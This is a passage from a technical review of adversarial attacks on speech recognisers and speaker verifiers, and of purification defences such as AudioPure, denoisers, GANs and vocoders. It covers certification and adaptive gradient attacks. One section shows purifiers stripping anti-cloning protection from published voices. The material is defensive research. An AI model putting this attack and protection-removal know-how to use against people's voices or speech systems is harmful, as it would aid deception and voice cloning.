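The noise is far larger than the perturbation δ at each sample, but the observer still succeeds by subtracting the known recording, multiplying what remains by δ sample by sample, and adding up the products. Over 16,000 samples, the perturbation's contribution to the sum grows 16,000-fold, while the noise's contribution grows only about 126-fold (√16,000) because the noise partly cancels.

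The table repeats the calculation at other depths for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, using DiffWave's noise schedule for spoken digits. The last column shows the most that the perturbation could change the probability of any answer, whatever network processes the noised recording.

| Depth | Signal-to-noise ratio | Separation (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in an answer's probability |
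|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 dB | 25.3 | 320 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 dB | 10.3 | 53 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 dB | 3.4 | 5.8 | 91% |
| 35 | −8 dB | 1.0 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 66 | −14 dB | 0.5 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 117 | −20 dB | 0.25 | 0.03 | 10% |

At depth 3, the noise alone places practically no limit on the attacker, though an attack can still fail. Two unrelated one-second recordings at this amplitude are about 17.9 apart, 71 times the length of the perturbation, so an ideal reverse process would have enough information left to recover the right word. Any protection AudioPure has at this depth must come largely from how its network and the classifier treat the perturbation, and only an attack on both together can test that.

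### Certification by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does provide a guarantee for individual inputs. The method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, starts with any classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

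R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, an answer that wins 69% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.25.

The proof uses the same separation as the calculation above. Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives the answer with probability p around x, and look for the one that does worst around x + δ. It is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of giving the answer falls to

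Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about f. It can therefore contain a purifier, and if that purifier handles noisy inputs badly, p falls and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee still holds.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from repeated runs and uses a cautious lower bound, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified a spoken-command classifier with 10,000 copies per recording. At every noise level tested, the median radius was 3.2σ, the maximum possible with that many copies.

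A classifier that has never encountered heavy noise will have a low p, and this is where a purifier helps. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary image classifier. Dividing the noised input by √ᾱ leaves x plus noise with

σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ

so they look up the depth that matches the chosen σ, estimate the clean image in one use of the network, and classify it. On images, this one-shot estimate gave higher accuracy than running all the reverse steps. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the fresh noise in each extra step destroys information.

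### AudioPure's certified accuracy

Wu and colleagues applied this method to spoken digits with 100,000 noisy copies per recording. Certified accuracy is the percentage of recordings for which the vote is correct and the certified radius is at least the value shown.

| Classifier | σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noise | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
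| Ordinary, with AudioPure | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noise | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary, with AudioPure | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, AudioPure certifies 40% of recordings and a classifier trained on noisy audio certifies 39%, which is effectively a tie. AudioPure's lead is larger at larger radii.

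A radius of 0.253 would cover both budgets in AudioPure's attack tests, because it is also the largest L2 norm that the L-infinity limit allows over one second of audio. The 0.25 column is just below this radius, so the figure at 0.253 is presumably still close to 40%. A lower σ might give a better result, since Cohen and colleagues found that less noise certifies small radii with higher accuracy, but Wu and colleagues report only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

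The paper's appendix writes the noisy input as x + √σ · z, which makes σ a variance, but the radius formula requires a standard deviation. The two are equal for σ = 1.0, but for σ = 0.5 the noise in the appendix has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the radius calculation used 0.5, the table understates the radii, and a radius of 0.25 should be 0.35. The appendix's formula is probably a slip in notation, since Carlini and colleagues use the same values as standard deviations. The 40% figure holds as a lower bound either way.

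Radii from different audio papers are harder to compare because they depend on loudness. Doubling a recording's amplitude halves the relative size of a fixed radius. Park and colleagues certified 92% of spoken commands with a median radius of 0.064, numerically about a quarter of AudioPure's 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratios they report imply recordings with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1. If AudioPure's digits have an amplitude of about 0.1, its radius is about 39 times as large relative to the speech. Park and colleagues also warn that adding the noise to a spectrogram certifies robustness only to changes in the spectrogram. A certificate for a purifier such as DiffSpec would therefore not cover changes to the waveform unless the noise was added to the waveform first.

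### Why the certificate does not cover the attacked system

AudioPure reaches 84% accuracy under attack by adding noise at depth 3, running the reverse steps and classifying the result once. The certified version with σ = 0.5 instead adds noise equivalent to a depth of about 66 on DiffWave's schedule, uses the one-shot estimate and takes a vote. The heavier noise lowers accuracy on clean recordings from 97% at depth 3 to 45% in the certified version.

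The certification formula also applies at depth 3 but gives a much weaker guarantee. With σ = 0.0245 and 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.093, a little over a third of the 0.253 budget. To certify the full budget at that noise level, the pipeline would have to fail on fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁴, a rate that no feasible number of samples could confirm.

The guarantee depends on a vote over many noisy copies, so an operator who wants it has to run the purifier many times on every recording. If the right answer wins on 69% of noisy copies, a single run is wrong 31% of the time even without an attack, and a perturbation at the edge of the certified radius can raise that to 50%. Cohen and colleagues' image classifier abstained on 12% of inputs when it voted over 100 copies, because the result was too close to call, and on 1% when it voted over 10,000. Wu and colleagues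 measured 0.55 seconds for one use of the diffusion network plus classification. At that speed, running 100 copies in sequence would take 55 seconds for each second of speech, although running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

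## Tests in which the attacker ignores the purifier

A test in which the attacker ignores the purifier can measure how well the purifier repairs recordings that attackers have already made, how much it harms clean speech and how long it takes to run. It can't measure security against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

Many kinds of processing can disrupt an optimised perturbation, because it often depends on fine details of the waveform. Even a purifier that would fail under direct attack can disrupt it. The purifier is also one more network to attack, and an attack computed on the recogniser alone would not reveal any weakness in it. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) hid noise in recordings so that speech enhancers output speech with an entirely different meaning, although diffusion enhancers with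 random sampling resisted the attack.

### Denoisers and speech enhancers

Sreeram and colleagues put their perceptual-loss denoiser in front of the DeepSpeech recogniser and tested it on about five hours of read English from LibriSpeech. They used the Kenansville attack, which splits a recording into its frequency components and deletes the weakest ones. The attack needs no access to the recogniser's weights and doesn't try to produce a particular wrong phrase. The table gives word error rates against the true words. A lower signal-to-noise ratio means the attack changed the recording more.

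| Attack strength | No defence | Public speech enhancer | Enhancer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 83.38% | 70.42% | 71.31% |
| 15 dB | 56.53% | 43.46% | 42.04% |
| 20 dB | 27.69% | 21.73% | 19.93% |
| 25 dB | 14.81% | 13.81% | 12.59% |
| 30 dB | 11.35% | 11.17% | 10.82% |
| No attack | 9.92% | 9.99% | 10.03% |

At 20 dB, the attack adds 17.8 percentage points of error, and the fine-tuned denoiser removes 7.8 of them. The public enhancer accounts for most of that reduction and fine-tuning for the other 1.8 points. Fine-tuning introduced both new training noise and the perceptual loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The denoiser barely degrades clean speech.

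Kenansville is an odd test for a denoiser because it removes sound, so the denoiser has to fill gaps instead of removing something the attacker added. The attack also has no optimised perturbation to disrupt. Sreeram and colleagues left attacks that use the recogniser's gradients to future work. They describe their denoiser as completely differentiable, so an attacker could backpropagate through it without approximation.

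Yang and colleagues tested their self-attention U-Net against a harder attack, which used targeted perturbations designed to survive playback through a loudspeaker. The perturbations were about 10 dB below the speech and were meant to make DeepSpeech output "open the door". The U-Net reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 83% and the word error rate, apparently measured against the true words, from 85.90% to 66.12%. It also reduced the success rate of an attack computed by evolutionary search, without gradients, from 91% to 79%.

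Adding adversarial training greatly improves the results, to a word error rate of 17.15% and an attack success rate of 18%. The same table lists 19.37% and 27% for adversarial training with no enhancer, so the training must have changed the recogniser itself. The enhancer then lowers the word error rate by about two percentage points and the attack success rate by nine.

A defence that works against older attacks may also fail against newer ones. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on tokenizers, the networks that convert speech into discrete symbols for other models. After a modern denoiser had processed the attacked recordings, Whisper still had a word error rate of 96.8%, and another recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR, had a rate of 42.9%. AudioPure was the best defence tested, but the error rate with it was still 21.6%.

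### What counts as a success

Under the usual measure, a targeted attack on a recogniser fails if the transcript differs at all from the attacker's phrase. A purifier can therefore easily reach a perfect score without recovering what the speaker said.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied AudioPure's method to 300 short, 300 medium and 300 long English sentences from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. They attacked DeepSpeech with C&W, the method from *Audio Adversarial Examples*. The attack ran for up to 5,000 iterations per recording and lowered the permitted loudness of the perturbation each time it succeeded. The table shows their results for the long sentences, which last six to seven seconds. Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate against the true words.

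| Purification depth | Target phrase transcribed exactly | Character accuracy, clean speech | Character accuracy, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purifier) | 94.33% | 86.07% | 24.67% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73.99% | 35.58% |
| 2 | 0% | 64.84% | 40.05% |
| 3 | 0% | 57.86% | 43.94% |
| 4 | 0% | 52.16% | 44.90% |
| 5 | 0% | 47.46% | 44.39% |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two diffusion steps completely defend against the attack. The attacker's phrase does disappear, but the attack counts as a failure if even one letter of the 14-word phrase is wrong. After two steps, about 60% of the characters in attacked sentences are still wrong, so a voice assistant protected this way would not make the restaurant reservation the attacker wanted but would still fail to understand its owner.

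The two accuracy columns converge as depth increases, mostly because the purifier damages clean speech. Between depths 2 and 5, accuracy on attacked sentences rises by 4 points, while accuracy on clean ones falls by 17. The purifier has the same number of layers and the same noise schedule as DiffWave's model of spoken digits, so it had probably never been trained on sentences, which likely explains the damage.

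In the same experiments, Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier to detect attacks. They transcribed each recording with and without purification and flagged it as adversarial if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeded 0.57. This caught 94% to 98% of attacked recordings, but it also flagged 19% to 24% of clean ones, which is too many for everyday use. The attacker in this test did not try to avoid detection.

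WavePurifier, which purifies whole sentences, recovers far more of the speech. Guo and colleagues made 100 pairs, each with a sentence from the TIMIT speech collection and a target command, and attacked each pair in three ways. C&W and SpecPatch, which adds a short patch of sound designed to work across different sentences, targeted DeepSpeech. Qin-I, which hides its perturbation where human hearing is least sensitive, targeted Google's Lingvo recogniser. Before purification, C&W succeeded in 100% of cases, SpecPatch in 87% and Qin-I in 96%.

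Guo and colleagues count a purification as successful if the character error rate against the true words falls below 0.25. WavePurifier succeeded on 98% of the C&W examples and all of the others, whereas ordinary signal processing and noise reduction reached at most 64%. The threshold is generous. If someone said "turn on the light" and the recogniser returned "turn off the light", the character error rate would be 2/17, or 0.12, and the purification would count as a success. The average character error rates are more informative. They were about 0.1 for C&W, 0.05 for Qin-I and 0.2 for SpecPatch. For SpecPatch, the word error rate was around 0.3, so nearly a third of the words were wrong even though every purification counted as a success.

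Guo and colleagues justify the threshold by pointing out that automatic text correction can remove about a quarter of character errors. Their own trial on ten attacked recordings gives that claim little support. Two spelling correctors barely reduced the errors. A third tool, which replaces each transcript with the nearest phrase from a fixed list, brought WavePurifier's character error rate down to about 5%. This tool could help a device that has a short list of commands, but not one that takes dictation.

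### Sentence accuracy and the speech GANs

Sentence accuracy is stricter than word error rate because it counts only sentences that the recogniser transcribes perfectly. Papers on GAN defences for speech report both. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested their Sobolev Defense-GAN against six attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo, using recordings from Common Voice and LibriSpeech. Some attacks used gradients, others used genetic search, and several simulated playback in a room. Word error rates after purification ranged from 3.29% to 6.79%, but sentence accuracy ranged from 73% to 83%, so 17% to 27% of sentences still contained an error. Against C&W, the word error rate was 4.21% and sentence accuracy was 79%.

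*Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) describes the earlier version of this defence. Its generator receives a class label as well as the latent vector, and the method reuses the phase of the attacked recording. The reported word error rate was 5.37% against C&W on DeepSpeech (sentence accuracy 78%), 3.97% against a genetic attack on the same recogniser (68%), and 7.26% against an attack on Lingvo optimised for many simulated rooms (67%).

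When the same researchers measured the class-conditional GAN again for their Sobolev paper, its word error rates were much higher, at 14.52%, 14.98% and 14.46%. The error rate for simple audio compression rose even more, from 3.81% to 27.41% against the genetic attack. The later test may have included more long recordings, on which the class-conditional GAN can become unstable, but this would not explain the increase for compression. Either paper's ranking of defences depends heavily on the test set.

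The low error rates are also hard to reconcile with the results of Kühne and colleagues, whose DeepSpeech model got 14% to 22% of characters wrong on clean Common Voice recordings with no purifier. Word error rates are normally higher than character error rates, yet the GAN papers report word error rates well below these figures on attacked speech. The recogniser versions and recordings differ, and the GAN tests may have used only sentences that the recogniser handled well. The 2020 paper mentions setting sentence accuracy to 100% for a consistent evaluation, which may refer to such a selection. Neither paper's results table gives a baseline for unattacked speech.

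### Sound quality as a measure of defence

Some papers evaluate a purifier partly by automatic scores of sound quality. The most common is PESQ, which compares a processed recording with the original and estimates how people would rate it, up to about 4.5. Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that their U-Net raised PESQ on adversarial speech from 1.13 to 2.78. The paper's tables give a starting value of 1.31, so one figure probably has its digits swapped. The tables also give a final intelligibility score of 0.90, while the abstract gives 0.96.

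PESQ improved to 2.78 only when the training data included adversarial examples. When the purifier was trained on ordinary noise alone, PESQ fell to 1.18, even though the signal-to-noise ratio rose from −1.5 to 7.7 dB. Two standard quality measures can therefore give opposite results for the same purifier, and neither measures whether the recogniser now gets the words right.

In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) built a diffusion purifier called DAP and tested it on 1,000 verification trials from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews. They attacked the verification network ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of PGD and of BIM, a closely related method. The perturbations were about 40 dB quieter than the speech, or a hundredth of its amplitude. PGD raised the equal error rate from 0.83% to 91.7%.

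The attacked recordings had a PESQ of 4.41 before purification, close to the maximum, because the perturbation was almost inaudible. DAP reduced this to 3.12 while bringing the equal error rate down to 3.3% in the better of its two versions. Added white noise gave a similar error rate, but a PESQ of only 1.56. PESQ alone is not enough to rank purifiers, because one that left the attacked recordings unchanged would score best. In a listening test with 50 purified recordings, five people noticed no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

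DAP's two versions differ only in how long they were trained:

| System | Clean speech | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0.83% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| DAP, 1,000 training iterations | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| DAP, 80,000 training iterations | 1.3% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

Longer training halves the equal error rate on clean speech but doubles it under PGD. The increase may occur because a network that reproduces its input more faithfully also reproduces more of the perturbation. DAP's training data included adversarial examples made with PGD, so the PGD column shows performance on a kind of attack used in training.

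In another experiment, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 raised the equal error rate of the undefended network from 83% to 99%, but with DAP the rate rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. The extra steps optimised the perturbation only for the undefended network, so the small rise is weak evidence that DAP resists stronger attacks. Including the purifier in each step would make a much better test.

It is unclear whether DAP adds noise to the recording before denoising it. The 2023 paper describes adding noise first, as AudioPure does, but the 2026 speaker-verification paper by Bai and colleagues describes DAP as running the whole reverse process directly on the attacked recording. If the later description is right, DAP has to remove the perturbation by denoising alone, without added noise to cover it.

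### Clean speech and running time

These tests' results are more reliable on harm to clean speech than on protection against attacks, because measuring that harm requires no adaptive attacker. The harm varies widely. The denoiser of Sreeram and colleagues raises the word error rate by 0.1 points, while two steps of AudioPure's method lower character accuracy on long sentences by 21 points.

A purifier that suits one task may also harm another. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that purifiers for speech recognition are designed to recover intelligible words, whereas detectors of synthetic speech rely on subtle traces of synthesis. A purifier can remove those traces without causing any transcription errors.

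Running time depends mostly on the diffusion model and the hardware. On a desktop computer with an older graphics card, WavePurifier took 8.9 seconds to clean a five-second command, about as long as DeepSpeech took to transcribe it. A server with eight much larger cards took 0.58 seconds. Kühne and colleagues ran a waveform purifier on a more recent consumer card, and it took 1.67 seconds at depth 1 and 4.84 seconds at depth 5 to clean a sentence lasting six to seven seconds. The final Sobolev Defense-GAN averaged between 27 and 159 search iterations per recording, depending on the attack.

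### Attempts at an adaptive test

Three of these papers consider an attacker who knows about the purifier. Yang and colleagues let the attacker observe the inputs and outputs of both the enhancer and the recogniser and use them in a two-step attack. The attack still produced the target phrase every time, but the perturbation needed about three times the amplitude, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 7.63 dB without the enhancer to −2.23 dB with it. At that level the perturbation is louder than the speech, so a listener would notice it.

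This much protection would be useful if the attack were close to the best available, but the paper does not say whether the attacker backpropagated through the enhancer. An attacker with a poor gradient also needs a louder perturbation, as the two-dimensional example at the start showed, so the result could come from either a robust enhancer or an inefficient attack.

In their 2020 paper on the class-conditional GAN, Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a short test with BPDA and acknowledge that the attack was effective. They had to increase the number of search steps by a factor of about 2.4 for DeepSpeech and 3.1 for Lingvo to get back to roughly the original error rates. They do not give error rates for the original number of steps, describe a new attack on the longer search, or specify which function replaced the search in the backward pass. The later Sobolev paper uses the same kind of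 search but has no adaptive test.

Guo and colleagues tried to compute gradients through WavePurifier but ran out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card. They assume an attacker with limited computing power and argue that such an attack would therefore be impractical. They also cite earlier work in which diffusion purifiers kept about 70% robust accuracy against adaptive attacks. But that work concerns other purifiers, and the server on which they timed WavePurifier had eight 48 GB cards. An attacker could rent similar hardware and would need it only while preparing the recording.

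Sreeram, Kühne and their colleagues report no adaptive attack. The paper on DAP does not report one either, and states that its attackers did not know about the defence.

### When the purifier serves the attacker

Speakers can also add perturbations to a recording before publishing it, to protect themselves from voice cloning models, which need only a few seconds of speech. People still recognise the voice, but a cloning model produces a voice that sounds like someone else. In this setting, the cloner uses the purifier to remove the protection, and the protector has to adapt to the purifier.

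In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three such protections (AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard) against six cloning models, using five sentences from each of 25 LibriSpeech speakers. They measured cloning success by how often two speaker verification systems accepted the cloned speech as the real speaker's. In most tests, the protector had full access to the cloning model but ignored the purifier.

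The strongest purifier was Fan and colleagues' own, PhonePuRe, which works in two stages. First, a waveform diffusion model at depth 3 processes the speech one second at a time. A second diffusion model then refines the result, guided by the transcript. Software finds when each speech sound occurs and gives the model an average spectrogram for that sound. Fan and colleagues trained this second model on clean recordings paired with their purified versions, without any protected speech. They could do so because a cloning model responds similarly to purified clean speech and purified protected speech.

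The table averages the acceptance rates over the three protections. An automatic model rates the naturalness of the cloned speech on a scale from 1 to 5. Clones of unprotected speech score 3.42.

| Recordings given to the cloner | Accepted by system 1 | Accepted by system 2 | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 10% | 10% | 3.16 |
| Protected, then WavePurifier | 42% | 39% | 3.34 |
| Protected, then AudioPure | 60% | 65% | 3.14 |
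| Protected, then PhonePuRe | 71% | 82% | 3.36 |

Even AudioPure, which was designed for single-word commands, defeats the protection in most cases. Quality scores are a poor guide to cloning success here too, since clones made after WavePurifier sound more natural than those made after AudioPure but pass verification much less often. AntiFake is the most resistant protection, with AudioPure recovering only 40% to 45% acceptance. Fan and colleagues describe the purified recordings as muffled, and found that purification made different speakers harder for the cloning models to distinguish. Losing the differences between speakers matters little for a recogniser that only has to identify words, but cloning depends on them.

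The ablation shows that both stages are needed for the highest acceptance rate. On the first verification system, the diffusion purifier alone gives 60% acceptance and the refinement model alone gives 35%. Together they reach 70% without the transcript and 71% with it. Adding diffusion steps cannot replace refinement, because performance improves at first and then declines as the speech becomes blurred.

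Fan and colleagues also tested protectors who know about the purifier, using AttackVC and a single cloning model. One protector used 150 steps of identity BPDA, with up to 15 runs for EOT. Another applied the adjoint method, only to the first stage of PhonePuRe; this method saves memory by reconstructing the diffusion process backwards. Even when BPDA averaged over 15 runs, more than 80% of the clones passed the second verification system, compared with 94% in the main test, where the protector ignored the purifier.

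Fan and colleagues' experiments don't fully support their conclusion that adaptive protection remains difficult even with full access to the gradients, because no protector used the exact gradient of both stages. Identity BPDA ignores what the purifier does to the recording, and the adjoint attack leaves out the refinement model. Averaging over more runs had little effect, but this doesn't show whether exact gradients would work better, since an average of inaccurate gradients can still point in the wrong direction.

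Still, a test with an opponent unaware of the purifier is more realistic for voice protection than for a recogniser. An attacker on a recogniser can study the purifier before preparing the recording, but someone protecting a voice from cloning has to publish the recording first. The cloner can then try several purifiers on it, including ones that did not exist when the speaker added the protection.

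## Attacks that differentiate through denoisers, speech enhancers and GANs

Denoisers, speech enhancers and vocoders consist of ordinary differentiable layers, so an attacker who has their weights can compute the exact gradient of the defended pipeline. Athalye and colleagues point out that plain backpropagation through a smooth preprocessor and the classifier together is often enough to break the defence. Some tests of speech purifiers use BPDA's approximate gradient anyway, which can determine the result.

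### One vocoder, two gradients

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) put the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder in front of a recogniser that identifies which of 40 people is speaking. They attacked this pipeline both with BPDA and by backpropagating through the vocoder and recogniser together. They did the same with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a spectrogram into a small random code and rebuilds the spectrogram from it. They attacked their Defense-GAN only with BPDA, because they considered its search non-differentiable.

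The table gives accuracy in percent. BIM is PGD with an L-infinity budget and no random start, and it apparently uses seven steps here. C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed budget.

| Purifier and attack | Clean | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Vocoder, BPDA | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder, exact gradient | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
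| Autoencoder, BPDA | 98.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 56.1 |
| Autoencoder, exact gradient | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 50.2 |
| Defense-GAN, BPDA | 95.9 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 60.9 |

At a budget of 0.01, the vocoder's accuracy is 99.5% with the BPDA gradient and 0.8% with the other gradient. Running the BPDA attack for longer would not have exposed the problem, since accuracy was still above 99% after 50 or 100 steps. Accuracy also levels off when an attack uses a poor gradient, so a plateau doesn't show that the attack is close to optimal, although evaluators often treat it that way.

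Even the exact C&W attack leaves 37.5% of recordings correctly classified, probably more because the attack was weak than because the vocoder is robust. An attack with no limit on loudness should eventually succeed on every recording, but this one took only ten gradient steps for each setting it tried.

The Defense-GAN produced over-smoothed spectrograms, so Joshi and colleagues mixed each one in equal parts with the input spectrogram. When they raised the GAN's share to 75%, accuracy on clean speech fell to 72%. The equal mixture keeps clean accuracy high, but it also passes the attacked spectrogram to the recogniser at half weight.

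The paper's abstract recommends combining the vocoder with random noise and reports 93% average accuracy for the pair. This matches the BPDA results, which average 93.5% over twelve attack settings. With exact gradients, the average over the same settings is 76.4%. The same noise without a vocoder, applied to a recogniser fine-tuned on noisy speech, averages 76.0%, so the vocoder seems to add almost nothing once the attacker differentiates through it.

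The noise is also very loud, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages may overstate its benefit. When Joshi and colleagues ran the BPDA attack for 50 or 100 steps, the accuracy of the combination fell from about 95% to between 70% and 78%. They don't report an exact-gradient attack of that length on the combination.

### The attacker's phrase and the speaker's words

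Żelasko and colleagues attacked the same kind of vocoder jointly with DeepSpeech 2, using a targeted attack that hides its perturbation under louder parts of the recording. They used 100 sentences and a version of DeepSpeech 2 trained on noisy speech, and measured the word error rate against both the true words and the attacker's phrase.

| Setup | WER against the true words | WER against the attacker's phrase |
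|---|---|---|
| No vocoder | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| Vocoder, attacker unaware of it | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Vocoder, attacked jointly | 97.6% | 93.0% |

Żelasko and colleagues describe the joint attack as partially defended, because the attacker's phrase still does not appear in the transcript. That is a fair description for a voice assistant, which might otherwise obey a command to unlock a door. For dictation or captioning, the defence fails completely, because the transcript is as wrong as it was without the vocoder.

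The vocoder was also only partly responsible for blocking the phrase. Training the recogniser on noisy speech had already raised the error rate against the phrase from 5.1% to 82.6%, and the vocoder added about ten points. The attack was short, with at most 100 steps to find a working perturbation and 25 to make it less audible. Żelasko and colleagues had chosen these settings to succeed against the undefended recogniser. A longer attack, or one that averaged over the vocoder's random input, might make the defended recogniser transcribe the phrase.

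The vocoder can increase the word error rate when perturbations are small. Under seven steps of PGD at a budget of 0.001, the error rate against the true words was 44.2% for the vocoder and recogniser attacked jointly, and 30.1% for the same recogniser without a vocoder. Some of this gap arises because the vocoder degrades clean speech, raising the error rate from 13.2% to 17.5%. At a budget of 0.01, the vocoder lowered the error rate from 87.5% to 76.7%.

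### Denoisers trained on stored attacks

A vocoder trained on clean speech has not been trained on adversarial perturbations, so a denoiser trained to remove them might do better. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, using a Conv-TasNet denoiser and a modern recogniser that gets 4.5% of words wrong on clean speech. They attacked the training recordings in advance, using PGD with 10 to 200 steps and a range of budgets, then trained the denoiser to recover the clean recording from each attacked one.

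Joshi and colleagues ran every attack on 100 sentences, backpropagating through both the denoiser and the recogniser. They were trying to make the recogniser output a target phrase. The table gives word error rates at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. FGSM takes a single step of the full permitted size. All the defended systems also add faint random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Against the attacker's phrase, 500 steps |
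|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 11.56% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.95% | 21.65% | 40.61% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 4.73% | 20.48% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned together | 5.22% | 6.00% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.64% | 9.65% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

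The denoiser trained on stored attacks removes about a third of the errors caused by seven steps of PGD but almost none of those caused by 500 steps, because its training set contained only attacks on the recogniser without the denoiser.

### Why fine-tuning becomes adversarial training

The last three rows of the table come from training against fresh attacks. For the version with a frozen recogniser F, Joshi and colleagues adjust the weights φ of the denoiser P to minimise

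average of J( F(P_φ(x + δ*)), y )

where δ* is the perturbation within the budget that makes J( F(P_φ(x + δ)), y ) as large as possible

Here J is the recogniser's own training loss and y is the true transcript. At each training step, an attacker searches for the perturbation that does most harm to the current pipeline. The developer then changes the denoiser so that the recogniser still produces the right words. This also changes the denoiser's weaknesses, so the attacker searches again at the next step.

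Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula with the recogniser's weights in place of φ. Here the denoiser is in effect the first few layers of a longer recogniser, and only those layers are trained. The loss measures only how well this particular recogniser transcribes the denoiser's output, so that output need not sound like clean speech.

The developer thus gives up much of what made a purifier attractive, and the protection depends on the attacks used in training. To fine-tune the recogniser alone, Joshi and colleagues used seven-step PGD attacks with budgets up to 0.02, and they apparently used the same settings for the versions with a denoiser. At a budget of 0.1, their best system still got 82.84% of words wrong against a 500-step attack.

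Which version is best depends on the attack. Averaged over five budgets, fine-tuning both networks lowers the word error rate under FGSM by 19.3 percentage points, while the frozen version raises it by about four. Under seven steps of PGD, the frozen version is best, lowering the rate by an average of 22.3 points. (The results show a decrease, although the abstract calls it an increase.) Under 500 steps, the frozen version is best again, with an average reduction of 45.1 points, but the reduction is 72 points at a budget of 0.01 and only 18 at 0.1.

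Against the frozen version, at a budget of 0.1, a single FGSM step causes a word error rate of 90.05%, more than seven steps of PGD (65.29%) or even 500 (82.84%). Athalye and colleagues list stronger one-step attacks among the signs that an iterative attack has got stuck. Loud noise could also explain the result, because FGSM moves nearly every sample by the full 0.1, and these attacks optimise for the target phrase, not for errors in the true words. An untargeted attack would help to tell the two explanations apart.

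Adding only the faint random noise to the undefended recogniser made the attack work better, lowering the error rate against the attacker's phrase from 40.71% to 16.37%. Noise this faint should hardly make a recogniser easier to control. More likely, 500 steps were too few to find the best perturbation. If so, that is another reason not to treat 25.40% as a reliable estimate of the worst an attacker could do to the frozen version.

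### The same denoiser on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues repeated the frozen-recogniser experiment on spoken digits as a comparison for AudioPure. They report 84% accuracy for AudioPure under the longer attack. The table shows accuracy in percent with an L-infinity budget of 0.002.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Conv-TasNet trained on stored attacks | 98 | 13 | 1 |
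| Conv-TasNet after adversarial fine-tuning | 90 | 52 | 41 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no purifier | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Defense-GAN with WaveGAN | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The 1% for the plain Conv-TasNet is among the most reliable results on speech purifiers. The network has no randomness and no step that blocks the gradient, so the attack doesn't need to average over random outputs or approximate the gradient. The network fails just as the denoiser of Joshi and colleagues did, though the task is different and the attack budget is much smaller.

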